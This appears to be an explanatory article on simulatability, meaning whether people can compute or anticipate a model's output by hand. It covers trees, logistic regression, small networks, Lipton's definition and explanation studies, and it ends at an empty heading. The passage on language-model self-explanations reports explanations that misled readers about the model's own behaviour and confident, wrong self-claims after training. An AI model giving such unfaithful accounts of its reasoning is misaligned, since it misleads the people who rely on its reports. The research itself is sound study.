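# Simulatability: whether a person can work out a model's prediction by hand, and why soft and weighted models make it hard

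## How trees, weighted sums and small networks produce a prediction

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can reproduce a model's output by carrying out its calculations in reasonable time. The term is used in research on interpretability, which studies how well people can understand machine learning models. A model here is a procedure that turns a description of a case (a loan applicant, a patient, a film review) into an output such as a probability or a yes or no. Some models amount to a short flow chart, while others require pages of multiplication.

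### Features, parameters and the two phases

A feature is one recorded property of a case, such as an applicant's income or the number of times a certain word occurs in a text. Parameters are the numbers and choices inside the model. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a set of past cases with known outcomes. During prediction, the parameters stay the same from one case to the next, and the model uses the features of each new case to produce an output.

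What follows covers only prediction. Training and prediction can differ enormously in difficulty, as they do for decision trees. Marton (2026) explains in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that the search for the best tree on a given dataset grows exponentially with the tree's depth, yet using a finished tree takes a handful of comparisons. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, likewise treats stepping through a prediction and understanding the training algorithm (for instance, whether it settles on a single solution) as separate kinds of transparency. A person who redoes a prediction needs to know the parameters, but not how they were learned.

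### Decision trees

A decision tree is a flow chart whose first node is called the root. At each node with branches below it, the reader compares one feature with a fixed number, the threshold, and the result determines which branch to take. A node with nothing below it is a leaf, and it holds the output. A path is the sequence of nodes from the root to a leaf, and the depth of the tree is the number of comparisons on its longest path.

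Take an invented tree that estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default, that is, fail to repay. It uses two features, income and debt, both in thousands. At the root the question is whether income exceeds 40. If it does not, the next question is whether debt exceeds 5; if it does, the next question is whether debt exceeds 20. That gives four leaves:

| Leaf | Income | Debt | Probability of default |
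|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 or less | 5 or less | 0.30 |
| B | 40 or less | more than 5 | 0.70 |
| C | more than 40 | 20 or less | 0.10 |
| D | more than 40 | more than 20 | 0.50 |

An applicant has an income of 42 and a debt of 18. The income is more than 40, so the high-income branch applies. The debt is not more than 20, so the path ends at leaf C, where the prediction is 0.10. Reaching this prediction takes two comparisons and no arithmetic, and doesn't require checking the debt threshold of 5 on the other branch.

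The numbers at the leaves usually come straight from the training data. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) use trees that test a single feature at each node, including one that predicts deaths in intensive care. The probability at each leaf is the share of positive cases among the training cases that reached it. Under this method, the 0.10 at leaf C means that one in ten past applicants with high income and low debt defaulted. A lender who wants a decision instead of a probability can add a cut-off, such as refusing anyone above 0.25.

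Leaves can also hold the decision itself, and paths can differ in length. In Marton's tree for approving credit, an applicant who already has a loan with the bank is refused after one comparison. If the applicant has no loan, the second comparison is between their account balance and 10,354.5. If the balance is high enough, a third compares their age with 26.5. The tree has a depth of three, but many applicants need fewer comparisons.

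Each applicant ends up at one leaf, however the tree branches. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) includes this in its definition of a decision tree, requiring every possible input to fit exactly one path. Each path amounts to an if-then rule. For leaf C, the rule is that if income is above 40 and debt is 20 or less, the probability of default is 0.10. A tree has as many rules as leaves, and *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) uses this number as one measure of a tree's complexity.

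The same prediction has an algebraic form, which looks pedantic here but becomes useful later. Multiply the value at each leaf by 1 if the applicant reaches that leaf and by 0 if not, then add everything up:

$$0 \times 0.30 + 0 \times 0.70 + 1 \times 0.10 + 0 \times 0.50 = 0.10$$

A hard tree always gives one leaf a weight of 1 in this sum and every other leaf a weight of 0. A soft tree uses fractions instead, so every leaf contributes to the output.

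### Weighted sums, the logistic function and softmax

A different kind of model uses all the features every time. Each feature has its own parameter, called a weight. The calculation multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and then adds one further constant, the bias:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Suppose a lender's model has a weight of −0.05 for income, a weight of 0.10 for debt and a bias of −0.5. For the applicant with income 42 and debt 18, the sum is −2.1 + 1.8 − 0.5 = −0.8. A reader can easily see from the signs of the weights that more income lowers the score and more debt raises it.

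A score of −0.8 cannot be a probability, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The logistic function, also called the sigmoid, converts it:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *e* is a constant of about 2.718. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive scores become close to 1, and large negative scores become close to 0. For −0.8, the calculation is 1 divided by (1 + 2.23), which is 0.31. A weighted sum followed by the logistic function is called logistic regression. Lipton reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

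The tree gave the same applicant 0.10. The predictions differ because these are two different models with different parameters. The models also respond differently to a change in the input. If the applicant's debt rises from 18 to 21, it crosses the tree's threshold of 20, and the tree's prediction jumps from 0.10 to 0.50. In the logistic regression, the same change moves the score from −0.8 to −0.5 and the probability from 0.31 to 0.38. Any change in debt shifts the logistic regression's probability, whereas the tree's prediction changes only when the debt crosses a threshold.

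Each additional feature adds another product to calculate and include in the sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, classify a short film review as positive or negative from six features, including the number of approving words (3, with a weight of 2.5) and the number of disapproving words (2, with a weight of −5.0). The six products and a bias of 0.1 add up to 0.833, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. A person can easily work out each product, but a mistake in any of them changes the final probability.

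When there are more than two possible outcomes, softmax replaces the logistic function. Say a loan can end in payment on time, late payment or default. The model computes a weighted sum for each outcome, using a different set of weights each time. Suppose these scores are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total, 11.11. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to 1.

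Softmax exaggerates differences between scores because it uses exponentials. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with six scores, the highest score, 3.2, gets a probability of 0.74, and the second highest, 1.2, gets only 0.10. A score two points higher than another always gets about 7.4 times the probability. When there are only two outcomes and one has its score fixed at 0, softmax gives the same result as the logistic function.

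### Neural networks and ensembles

A neural network consists of weighted sums arranged in layers. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the features, with its own weights and bias, and passes the result through a simple function. This is usually ReLU, which replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results become the inputs to the next layer, and so on up to the output. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. At the output, according to *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025), the logistic function suits problems with two classes and softmax suits those with more.

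Without the simple function between them, several layers could compute nothing more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. In the 2024 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the function's role with a task that no single unit can do. The inputs are two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One hidden unit adds the inputs. A second adds them and subtracts 1. Both replace negative results with 0, and the output is the first result minus twice the second. For inputs 1 and 0, the hidden results are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. For inputs 1 and 1, they are 2 and 1, so the output is 0.

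Jurafsky and Martin took those weights from a textbook solution; trained weights are rarely so tidy. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) put small trained networks on worksheets that a person can fill in using only arithmetic. One network has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. With inputs of −85 and −17, the person computes the first unit by multiplying −85 by −2.42 to get 205.7, multiplying −17 by 0, and adding the bias of 0.84, for a total of 206.54. The person then writes down "the bigger number of 0 and" the total, which is 206.54. The second unit comes to 16.42. The third comes to −112.91, which becomes 0.

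These three results go into the second hidden layer, where the totals are −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, and all three become 0. The output therefore receives only its own bias, −4.78, which the logistic function (with 2.7 standing in for *e*) turns into roughly 0.01. This is below the 0.5 threshold, so the answer is "No". Most of the work was unnecessary because the second layer contributed nothing, but a person filling in the sheet would learn this only by doing the sums. Networks in practical use have the same structure with far more units.

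An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, usually trees, by voting, averaging or adding. If three trees estimate an applicant's probability of default as 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, an ensemble that averages them predicts 0.20.

### Why redo a prediction by hand

Although a computer produces any of these outputs instantly, a person may want to repeat the work by hand to check a decision. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a machine-learned model. To defend the client, the attorney may want to verify that the score follows from the model and the client's actual details. A refused borrower is in a similar position. If a clerk typed a debt of 28 instead of 18 for the applicant above, the tree leads to leaf D and a default probability of 0.50, and anyone with the tree and the correct file can find the mistake in a minute.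 Lipton connects this kind of checking with the European Union rules, new when he wrote, under which people should be able to contest decisions made by algorithms. He argues that an explanation is useful to them only if it presents clear reasoning from claims that someone could show to be false, and if there is a way to change the decision when one of them is.

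## What it means to simulate a model by hand

The attorney and the borrower can check a prediction only if the calculation is short enough for a person to finish. In 2016, Lipton defined a model as simulatable if a human can take the input data and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation" that leads to the prediction. The 2018 journal version uses nearly the same wording.

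To simulate a model by hand, a person works through every calculation with the model's parameters in front of them. A loan officer who guesses the model's answer from experience hasn't simulated it, even if the guess is right.

Without the time limit, every model would be simulatable. Alan Turing based his account of computation on a person who works through a procedure by hand. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) points out that this account separates only finite procedures from infinite ones. A trained neural network is a finite procedure, so someone with enough sheets and years could run it. That paper then limits the person to a feasible amount of tape and time, which is roughly what "reasonable" means in Lipton's definition.

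Lipton also sets a stricter condition than the step-by-step one, that a person should be able to "contemplate the entire model at once". The 2016 text joins the two conditions with "in other words", as if they were the same. In 2018 Lipton connects them more loosely, giving the step-by-step calculation as an example of what full understanding would involve. A model that is large but quick to use can meet the step-by-step condition without meeting the stricter one.

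### What the definition leaves open

Lipton refers only to "a human". Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*, restate the test for a biologist. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) instead proposes a very low limit for anyone of normal cognition. A linear regression passes with at most two variables, and a decision tree passes with a depth of at most two and four leaves. The paper bases these limits on the capacity of short-term memory, which restricts someone working in their head much more than someone with a pencil, who can write down each product before starting the next.

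Lipton doesn't say whether the person may use a pencil, a calculator or any other aid. For the logistic regression in the loan example, most people could work out the score of −0.8 on paper, but few could turn it into a probability without a calculator. Working out a prediction is harder in hospitals, where staff may need to calculate a patient's risk at the bedside. They often use scoring systems, which are simple models that add or subtract points for each sign or test result. A checklist with one point per item is easier to use than one with varied points, and *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) warns that even terms such as +5 and −3 increase the mental arithmetic and may lead to errors under time pressure. A score that staff could work out at a desk may therefore be too hard to work out in an emergency ward.

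Lipton accepts that what counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that the limits of human cognition restrict disagreement to a couple of orders of magnitude in the 2016 text, or several in the 2018 one. In the 2016 text, Lipton also writes that most people could simulate a linear model with 20 parameters, and that few would suggest anyone could contemplate a thousand at once.

Researchers who build trees tend to set the size limit by convention. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, cap the depth at six, following earlier work on compact trees. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, use the same cap for standard decision trees. A tree of depth six can have 64 leaves, whereas *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* permits only four.

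It is also unclear how exact the answer must be. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) attributes a "reasonable error margin" to Lipton, though the definition doesn't contain one. The paper also notes that there is no specific protocol for measuring simulatability. One earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output. The 2020 paper instead used a survey with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output.

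Whether a person can simulate a model by hand can depend on how precise the answer must be. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 0.25. The logistic function reaches 0.25 at a score of about −1.10, so an applicant with a score of −0.8 is refused. Someone who knows this cutoff can reproduce the decision with two multiplications and some addition. To reproduce the applicant's probability of 0.31, they also need to compute an exponential.

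### Model size and inference cost

A balanced decision tree of depth 13, in which every path has 13 tests, has 8,191 internal nodes and 8,192 leaves. If a person needs five seconds per test, one prediction takes about a minute. Reading every internal node once at that speed takes more than eleven hours. The person can easily work through one prediction but cannot hold the whole tree in mind at once.

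Lipton concludes from cases like this that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a prediction. Size and computation differ so much in trees because each prediction skips most of the model. They are almost the same in a linear model, since every prediction uses every weight. Upadhya and Cohen similarly compare trees with generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. To follow a single prediction, the user has to consider all the curves in an additive model, but in a tree the number of nodes to consider is at most the tree's depth.

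A model can also be small but slow to run. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, chooses moves in a game by trying out many possible continuations. A person can learn the procedure in an hour, but using it to choose a single move on paper could take a very long time.

This method was the main example in an online forum discussion of Lipton's definition. One participant worried that the definition excluded any program stronger than a human player, because someone who could step through its calculations could play just as well. Another replied that training might produce a radically simple rule that nobody had thought of, which people could then apply by hand to play better than any human had before.

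The first participant proposed a different test, in which a person studies an algorithm for a few hours, gives back all the material and then has to run the algorithm with a pen and blank paper. Monte Carlo tree search passes, however long the calculation takes. A neural network fails unless it is small enough for a person to memorise its weights. Others objected that a large decision tree fails for the same reason, and the first participant agreed that only small trees are interpretable. One critic added that a person with enough time and paper can run any algorithm, so the real difference is how far each one can be compressed. Another suggested that someone could retrain the network by hand. The first participant answered that this would make the training procedure transparent, but not the trained model.

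The blank-sheet test removes the parameters that Lipton's definition supplies, and it does not count running time. It measures the size of the shortest description of the model that a person can learn. The attorney with a worksheet instead needs a calculation short enough to finish, even if the attorney forgets every number in it afterwards.

### Decomposability and algorithmic transparency

Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. Lipton distinguishes it from decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A tree node that picks out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150 has one. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on new data. The methods for training deep networks are powerful but lack such guarantees.

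A model can pass one of these tests and fail another:

- A bank replaces the names of its features with numbers before it releases a tree of depth 2. Anyone can check whether feature 17 is above 0.3 and follow the branch, but no outsider can explain what the test means. The tree is simulatable and not decomposable.
- A linear model estimates the risk of a disease from 5,000 blood measurements. Each weight shows how strongly one measurement is associated with the disease, and training has a unique solution. The model is decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but a prediction takes 5,000 multiplications.
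- The small network on Slack and colleagues' worksheet takes only 18 multiplications. A person can simulate it, although nobody could have guaranteed in advance that training would find good weights.

Intuitive meanings can also be less reliable than they seem. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu risk. The weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. This makes the weight hard to interpret but doesn't affect simulation by hand, which only requires multiplying by it.

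### Lookup tables, long lists and stored cases

A lender's model could be a table with a million rows, one for each possible combination of features, with the output listed beside it. If the rows are sorted, a person can rule out half of those left at each step and find the right one in about 20 comparisons. Judged by the work each prediction takes, the table is about as easy to use as a decision tree of depth 20. But it is far too large to take in as a whole, and it contains no general rule.

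For linear models, the number of non-zero weights matters most. A dense model with 1,000 features needs 1,000 multiplications per prediction. Lasso regression, a training method that sets many weights to exactly zero, might leave ten. Lipton notes that the definition agrees with the common view that sparse models are more interpretable than dense ones. *ConceptTree* (2026) compares a sparse linear model with a decision tree on robot tasks, using the same human-readable concepts as inputs. The tree reached a decision after roughly three to four tests on average. The linear model still combined weighted evidence from all its concepts each time, so there was no short chain of reasons to inspect.

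A nearest-neighbour model finds the training cases most similar to the new one and predicts the output by a vote among them. Its parameters are in effect the training data, so with 10,000 past applicants and ten features, a person has to work out 100,000 differences to find the closest applicants. Billa and colleagues count these models as interpretable because a user can trace each prediction back to the most similar cases, which is true once the computer has found them. Anyone can confirm that three of five neighbours defaulted, but confirming that no other applicant was closer means repeating the whole search.

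In a rule list, the first if-then rule that fits a case determines the output. With 500 rules, an applicant whose first match is the third rule needs three checks, while one who fits none needs 500. A person may therefore be able to simulate the list by hand for some applicants but not others. Single rules are also hard to read on their own, because rule 400 applies only to people who didn't fit any of the 399 before it.

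Trees can obscure a simple pattern even when every path is short. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two classes on either side of the line y = x. A linear model can separate them with one subtraction, but a tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate the line with a staircase of if-then rules. A person can simulate the tree by following these rules without noticing the line, and the paper describes the rules as no more informative to a human than the weights of a neural network.

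### Trees with a curve at each node

Upadhya and Cohen proposed shape generalized trees in 2025 to avoid long chains of tests on the same feature. Each node still tests one feature, but with a curve instead of a threshold. The user finds the feature's value on a plot and reads from the curve whether the case goes left or right. On one toy dataset, an ordinary tree needs six splits and a depth of four, while a shape generalized tree needs two nodes and a depth of two.

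One of their trees uses eye movements to predict whether a text is relevant to its reader. In one case, the feature *regressDur* is 100, *lastSaccLen* is 0 and *nWordsInTitle* is 4. The user checks that the first value is below 220, the second is below 5 and the third is between 4 and 5, so the prediction is "relevant". An ordinary tree would need two tests for the last check, one for each end of the range.

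A curve can also hide a lot of work inside one node. Upadhya and Cohen prove that there is no limit to how many nodes a curve can save. Their proof uses a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, which belongs to class 1 whenever

$$\cos(2\pi\omega x) \le 0$$

For ω = 100, an ordinary tree needs at least 101 nodes, while the shape generalized tree needs one. That node's curve crosses zero 200 times, far too often for anyone to read a value reliably from a plot. The node is much easier to simulate from its formula, because the cosine is negative whenever the decimal part of 100*x* is between 0.25 and 0.75. For example, if *x* is 0.123, then 100*x* is 12.3, and its decimal part is 0.3, so the cosine is negative.

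A later version makes the work at each node easier to count. In *Literati*, Upadhya and Cohen (2026) measure a curve's complexity by its number of change-points, where it switches between left and right. A curve with one change-point is an ordinary threshold. Their training method penalises every node and change-point, and caps the number of change-points per node. With a cap of three, a person can use a tree of depth six with at most 18 comparisons, against six for an ordinary tree of the same depth. It is still unknown whether people find it easier to work through fewer nodes with more complex tests. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledged in 2025 that curves may take more cognitive effort than thresholds, and left studies with human subjects to future work.

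The trees that Huynh and colleagues build for DNA also have more complex nodes. An ordinary tree that tests one position at a time has to be deep to detect even the four-letter pattern TATA. Their method uses a language model to propose richer features, such as the percentage of G and C in the first 20 positions. The tree becomes shallower, but a person has to count letters before making the comparison, so counting only the nodes on the path would understate the work of predicting by hand.

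### Lipton's conclusion and the wording of 2026

Lipton concludes that no class of model is inherently interpretable, including linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees. The 2016 text describes large models of these types as no more interpretable than deep neural networks, and the 2018 text suggests that they could be less transparent than a compact network. The parameter counts support this, since the worksheet network has 25 parameters and the dense linear model above has 1,000 weights. Lipton therefore argues that a claim that a model is interpretable should specify which definition it uses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a general agreement that rules, scores, regressions and trees are comprehensible when they have a limited number of parameters.

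Other papers from 2026 restate Lipton's test in ways that change which models pass. Huynh and colleagues require that a biologist can do the computations for a single example in reasonable time. They drop the requirement that a person can contemplate the whole model, so only the amount of computation per prediction matters, and the tree of depth 13 would pass. In *Literati*, Upadhya and Cohen write "simulability" and define it as a user's ability to trace and reproduce the path from root to leaf by hand. Their definition applies only to trees and has no time limit, although they add that a smaller model gives people a feasible chance of reconstructing its predictions. Their 2025 paper draws on *Interpretable machine learning* by Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), which lists simulatability alongside sparsity and modularity.

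Billa and colleagues define simulatability more strictly. They require that a person be able to inspect the entire model at once and also calculate its output, so the model must be small enough and inference must take few enough steps. Their definition of algorithmic transparency is much looser. Lipton applied the term to training, whereas they apply it to any model whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Read literally, that would include a neural network with published weights.

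They also give each type of model one main label. Trees count as simulatable, linear models as decomposable and nearest-neighbour models as algorithmically transparent. They limit the depth of their trees for this purpose, but a linear model with three weights is at least as easy to work out by hand as many of those trees. The label for a type of model is therefore a poor guide to a particular model.

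The term's meaning changes most in research on explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents this as the original meaning and cites papers from 2020 and 2024, although Lipton's definition is older. Under this definition, a person doesn't have to do any of the model's calculations, so a language model with billions of parameters can score well if its explanations make its answers easy to guess.

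## Calculating an output and anticipating an output

A person anticipates a model's output, rather than calculating it, when they guess it correctly from an explanation or from examples, as an experienced loan officer might. Some researchers call this simulatability and measure it by comparing people's guesses with the model's outputs.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Their method summarises a dataset by picking out typical examples, called prototypes, and examples that the prototypes represent badly, called criticisms. In a pilot study, three people each answered 21 questions by assigning a new image to one of two groups. To help them decide, they saw either all the images, only the prototypes, the prototypes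 with the criticisms, or a small random selection. Kim and colleagues recorded accuracy and minutes per question. Time matters here, as it does in Lipton's definition, but it is the time a person needs to reach a guess without working through a formula.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) named this task forward simulation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A person receives an explanation and an input and must state the model's output, even if that output is wrong. If a model wrongly predicts that a reliable applicant will default, the right answer is "default". They allow the explanation to be the model itself, so forward simulation can include calculation. For example, someone who receives the four-leaf loan tree can follow it to the output. In the experiments below, the explanation is instead a separate description of a model far too large to work through.

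### How researchers score a guess

The usual score is the share of outputs that people guess correctly, compared with the share they guess correctly without explanations:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without explanations}$$

Predictions made with an explanation need to be compared with predictions made without one, because a person can often do well with no explanation. If a lender's model approves 90% of applicants, someone who always answers "approve" is right 90% of the time. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) keeps the two conditions comparable by changing only whether the person sees an explanation. The person first receives a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed version. In the next round, the person receives the same material plus the model's explanation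 of its original answer, so any improvement should come from the explanation.

A high starting accuracy leaves little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the accuracy gain from explanations by the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the accuracy without explanations. A rise from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, so the normalised score is 0.33. A rise from 90% to 95% is smaller but removes half of the errors, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means the explanations misled people.

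### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Early experiments often lacked this comparison, or showed people explanations of the same cases they then had to predict, which made the task trivial when an explanation practically stated the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test to avoid both problems. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks on two tasks: whether an excerpt from a film review is positive, and whether a person in a census dataset earns more than $50,000 a year.

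In the forward test, the students studied 16 cases with the true labels and the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new cases. They returned to the same 16 cases, this time with explanations, and predicted the new cases again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, its true label and the network's output, and had to predict the output for an edited version of the case. They did this once without explanations and once with them. (Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking people which edit would change the output, but that is harder to do at scale.)

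Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases so that the network was right on half of them. Students who gave the true answer every time would therefore match the network only half the time. The edits also changed the network's output half the time.

They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a small weighted sum that imitates the network for inputs close to the case, and shows the weights of five features.
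- Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network's output very probably stays the same.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends with a different output.
- Prototype shows the most similar of a set of stored cases, together with the features that matter most for the similarity. It needs its own neural network, which classifies by these similarities.
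- Composite combines the other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the students received explanations. The columns for text and census data contain the same responses as the columns for the two tests, grouped differently.

| Method | Text | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
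| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME on the census data and Prototype in the counterfactual test. Before the explanations, the students answered correctly about 63% of the time on text and 71% on the census data. The uncertainty is roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so some of the other methods may help too. Giving people all the explanations at once had no clear benefit.

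In one item, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The edited sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and the students could not use it to predict the new output. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct, and no method raised accuracy above its level before explanations.

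The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME and Composite received the highest ratings, although Composite had no clear effect on accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with correct predictions. On text, for example, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 corresponded to a change in accuracy between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether an explanation helps people, though this result doesn't prove that they are useless.

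Even a reliable gain can be modest. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, asked 50 people to predict whether a language model had answered a question correctly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 58% of the time when they saw only the question and the model's answer, and 63.5% when they also saw its answers to simpler sub-questions. This task is easier than forward simulation in one respect, because participants didn't have to say what a wrong answer would be.

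### When a language model explains itself

Language models can generate explanations of their answers, and these often suggest how the model will answer other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines counterfactual simulatability as how well an explanation of one answer lets people predict the model's answers to related inputs. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a person will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation is precise if the model gives that answer.

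Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations on yes-or-no questions led to correct expectations a little over 80% of the time. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about the model. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.01 to 0.02), which agrees with Hase and Bansal's result on ratings.

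More recent results are mixed. Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that self-explanations improved predictions by both people and language models. Of the two language models making predictions, the stronger gained about 15 points and the weaker about 30, partly because the stronger already predicted better without explanations. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on cases such as patient profiles, and had five other language models guess their answers. Explanations from every model helped, with normalised scores of 0.11 to 0.37, but 5% to 15% of explanations led all five guessers to the wrong answer.

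*Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead examines unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the predictions of five simulators. Training the models to explain themselves produced confident, specific claims that were often wrong, which helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate. Explanations that help people predict ordinary classifications may therefore be of little use when people most need them.

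### ConSim and the problem of guessers who know the task

Several of these studies replaced the person with a language model to save money. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) did so on a large scale to compare concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal calculations using a few concepts. For a classifier that identifies a person's occupation from a short biography, one concept might consist of words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" and count in favour of "dentist".

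The procedure has three phases. The language model, called the simulator, first receives a description of the task and sometimes the concepts that matter for each class. It then receives example texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some cases, the concepts behind each output. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts without any explanation, since an explanation of those texts could reveal the answer. The score is the share of correct predictions. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers and methods with GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars.

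Poché and colleagues found that explanations made no detectable difference when the prompt contained the real class names, and the simulator seemed to be taking a shortcut. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0", explanations clearly helped. Different simulators ranked the explanation methods similarly, but the researchers acknowledged that they had no proof that people would rank them the same way.

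In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, by Poché and a partly different team, repeated the experiments with newer simulators and added other kinds of explanation. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only the task description and class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. The classifier was wrong on half the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct class would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Most likely, the simulators classified the texts themselves and made some of the same mistakes, perhaps because the same texts are confusing for both.

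The content of an explanation made little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had a mean score of 0.712. Telling the simulator explicitly to reproduce another classifier's outputs generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

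Hiding the class names gives a simulator another way to score well without learning anything about the classifier. The team tested an empty explanation that is just the class name, so that an output of "Class 0" comes with the concept "surgeon". This reveals what the hidden label means, and it outscored every real method. When names are hidden, an explanation may therefore score well because it leaks them. The team recommends comparing methods against this empty explanation and using more cases in which the classifier is wrong. All its simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

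### Having one ability without the other

People can anticipate outputs that they could not realistically calculate by hand. The network that Hase and Bansal used for the census data has two hidden layers of 50 units, so going from the first to the second alone takes 2,500 multiplications. Students with LIME explanations still predicted most of its outputs correctly. A good network for reading handwritten digits is even easier to anticipate. Anyone shown a clearly written 7 will guess that the output is 7, because they can read the digit themselves. Like the simulators with real class names, they know the task, so they don't need to know anything about the model.

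A person can also calculate a model's output without being able to anticipate it. Someone filling in Slack and colleagues' worksheet gets the right output by following the arithmetic, but could hardly guess it from the two inputs. In the one-node cosine tree, the decimal part of 100*x* decides the class, so the inputs 0.123, 0.128 and 0.133 belong to classes 1, 0 and 1. Applying this rule takes a few seconds, but someone who saw only a list of inputs and classes would probably find no pattern. Chen and colleagues point out that a larger model's raw weights describe it perfectly, but people can't use them to predict its outputs.

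Calculating a model's output and anticipating it are easy to confuse because a person can often do both with a small model. The forum post *how transparency changed over time* describes a simulatable model as one whose decision process a person can reproduce in their head and whose behaviour they can predict on new inputs. For a tree with four leaves, reproducing the process is the obvious way to predict the behaviour. As models grow, being able to do one no longer means being able to do the other.

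Calculating an output and anticipating it also serve different purposes. A defence attorney who correctly anticipates a risk model's output 80% of the time may be surprised by a client's score, but can't tell whether someone entered the wrong data or the guess was one of the 20% that fail. The attorney can find out by working through the calculation. Soft trees, ensembles and neural networks make that calculation longer in different ways, and the rest of the discussion concerns only calculation.

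## How well people simulate models, and how the effort is measured

Many people may fail to complete a calculation correctly even when it looks short enough to do on paper. Slack and colleagues, who designed the worksheets for small networks, tested this with 1,000 people recruited online and paid $3.50 each. Participants needed at least a high-school education, and each worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network.

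### A test with 1,000 people

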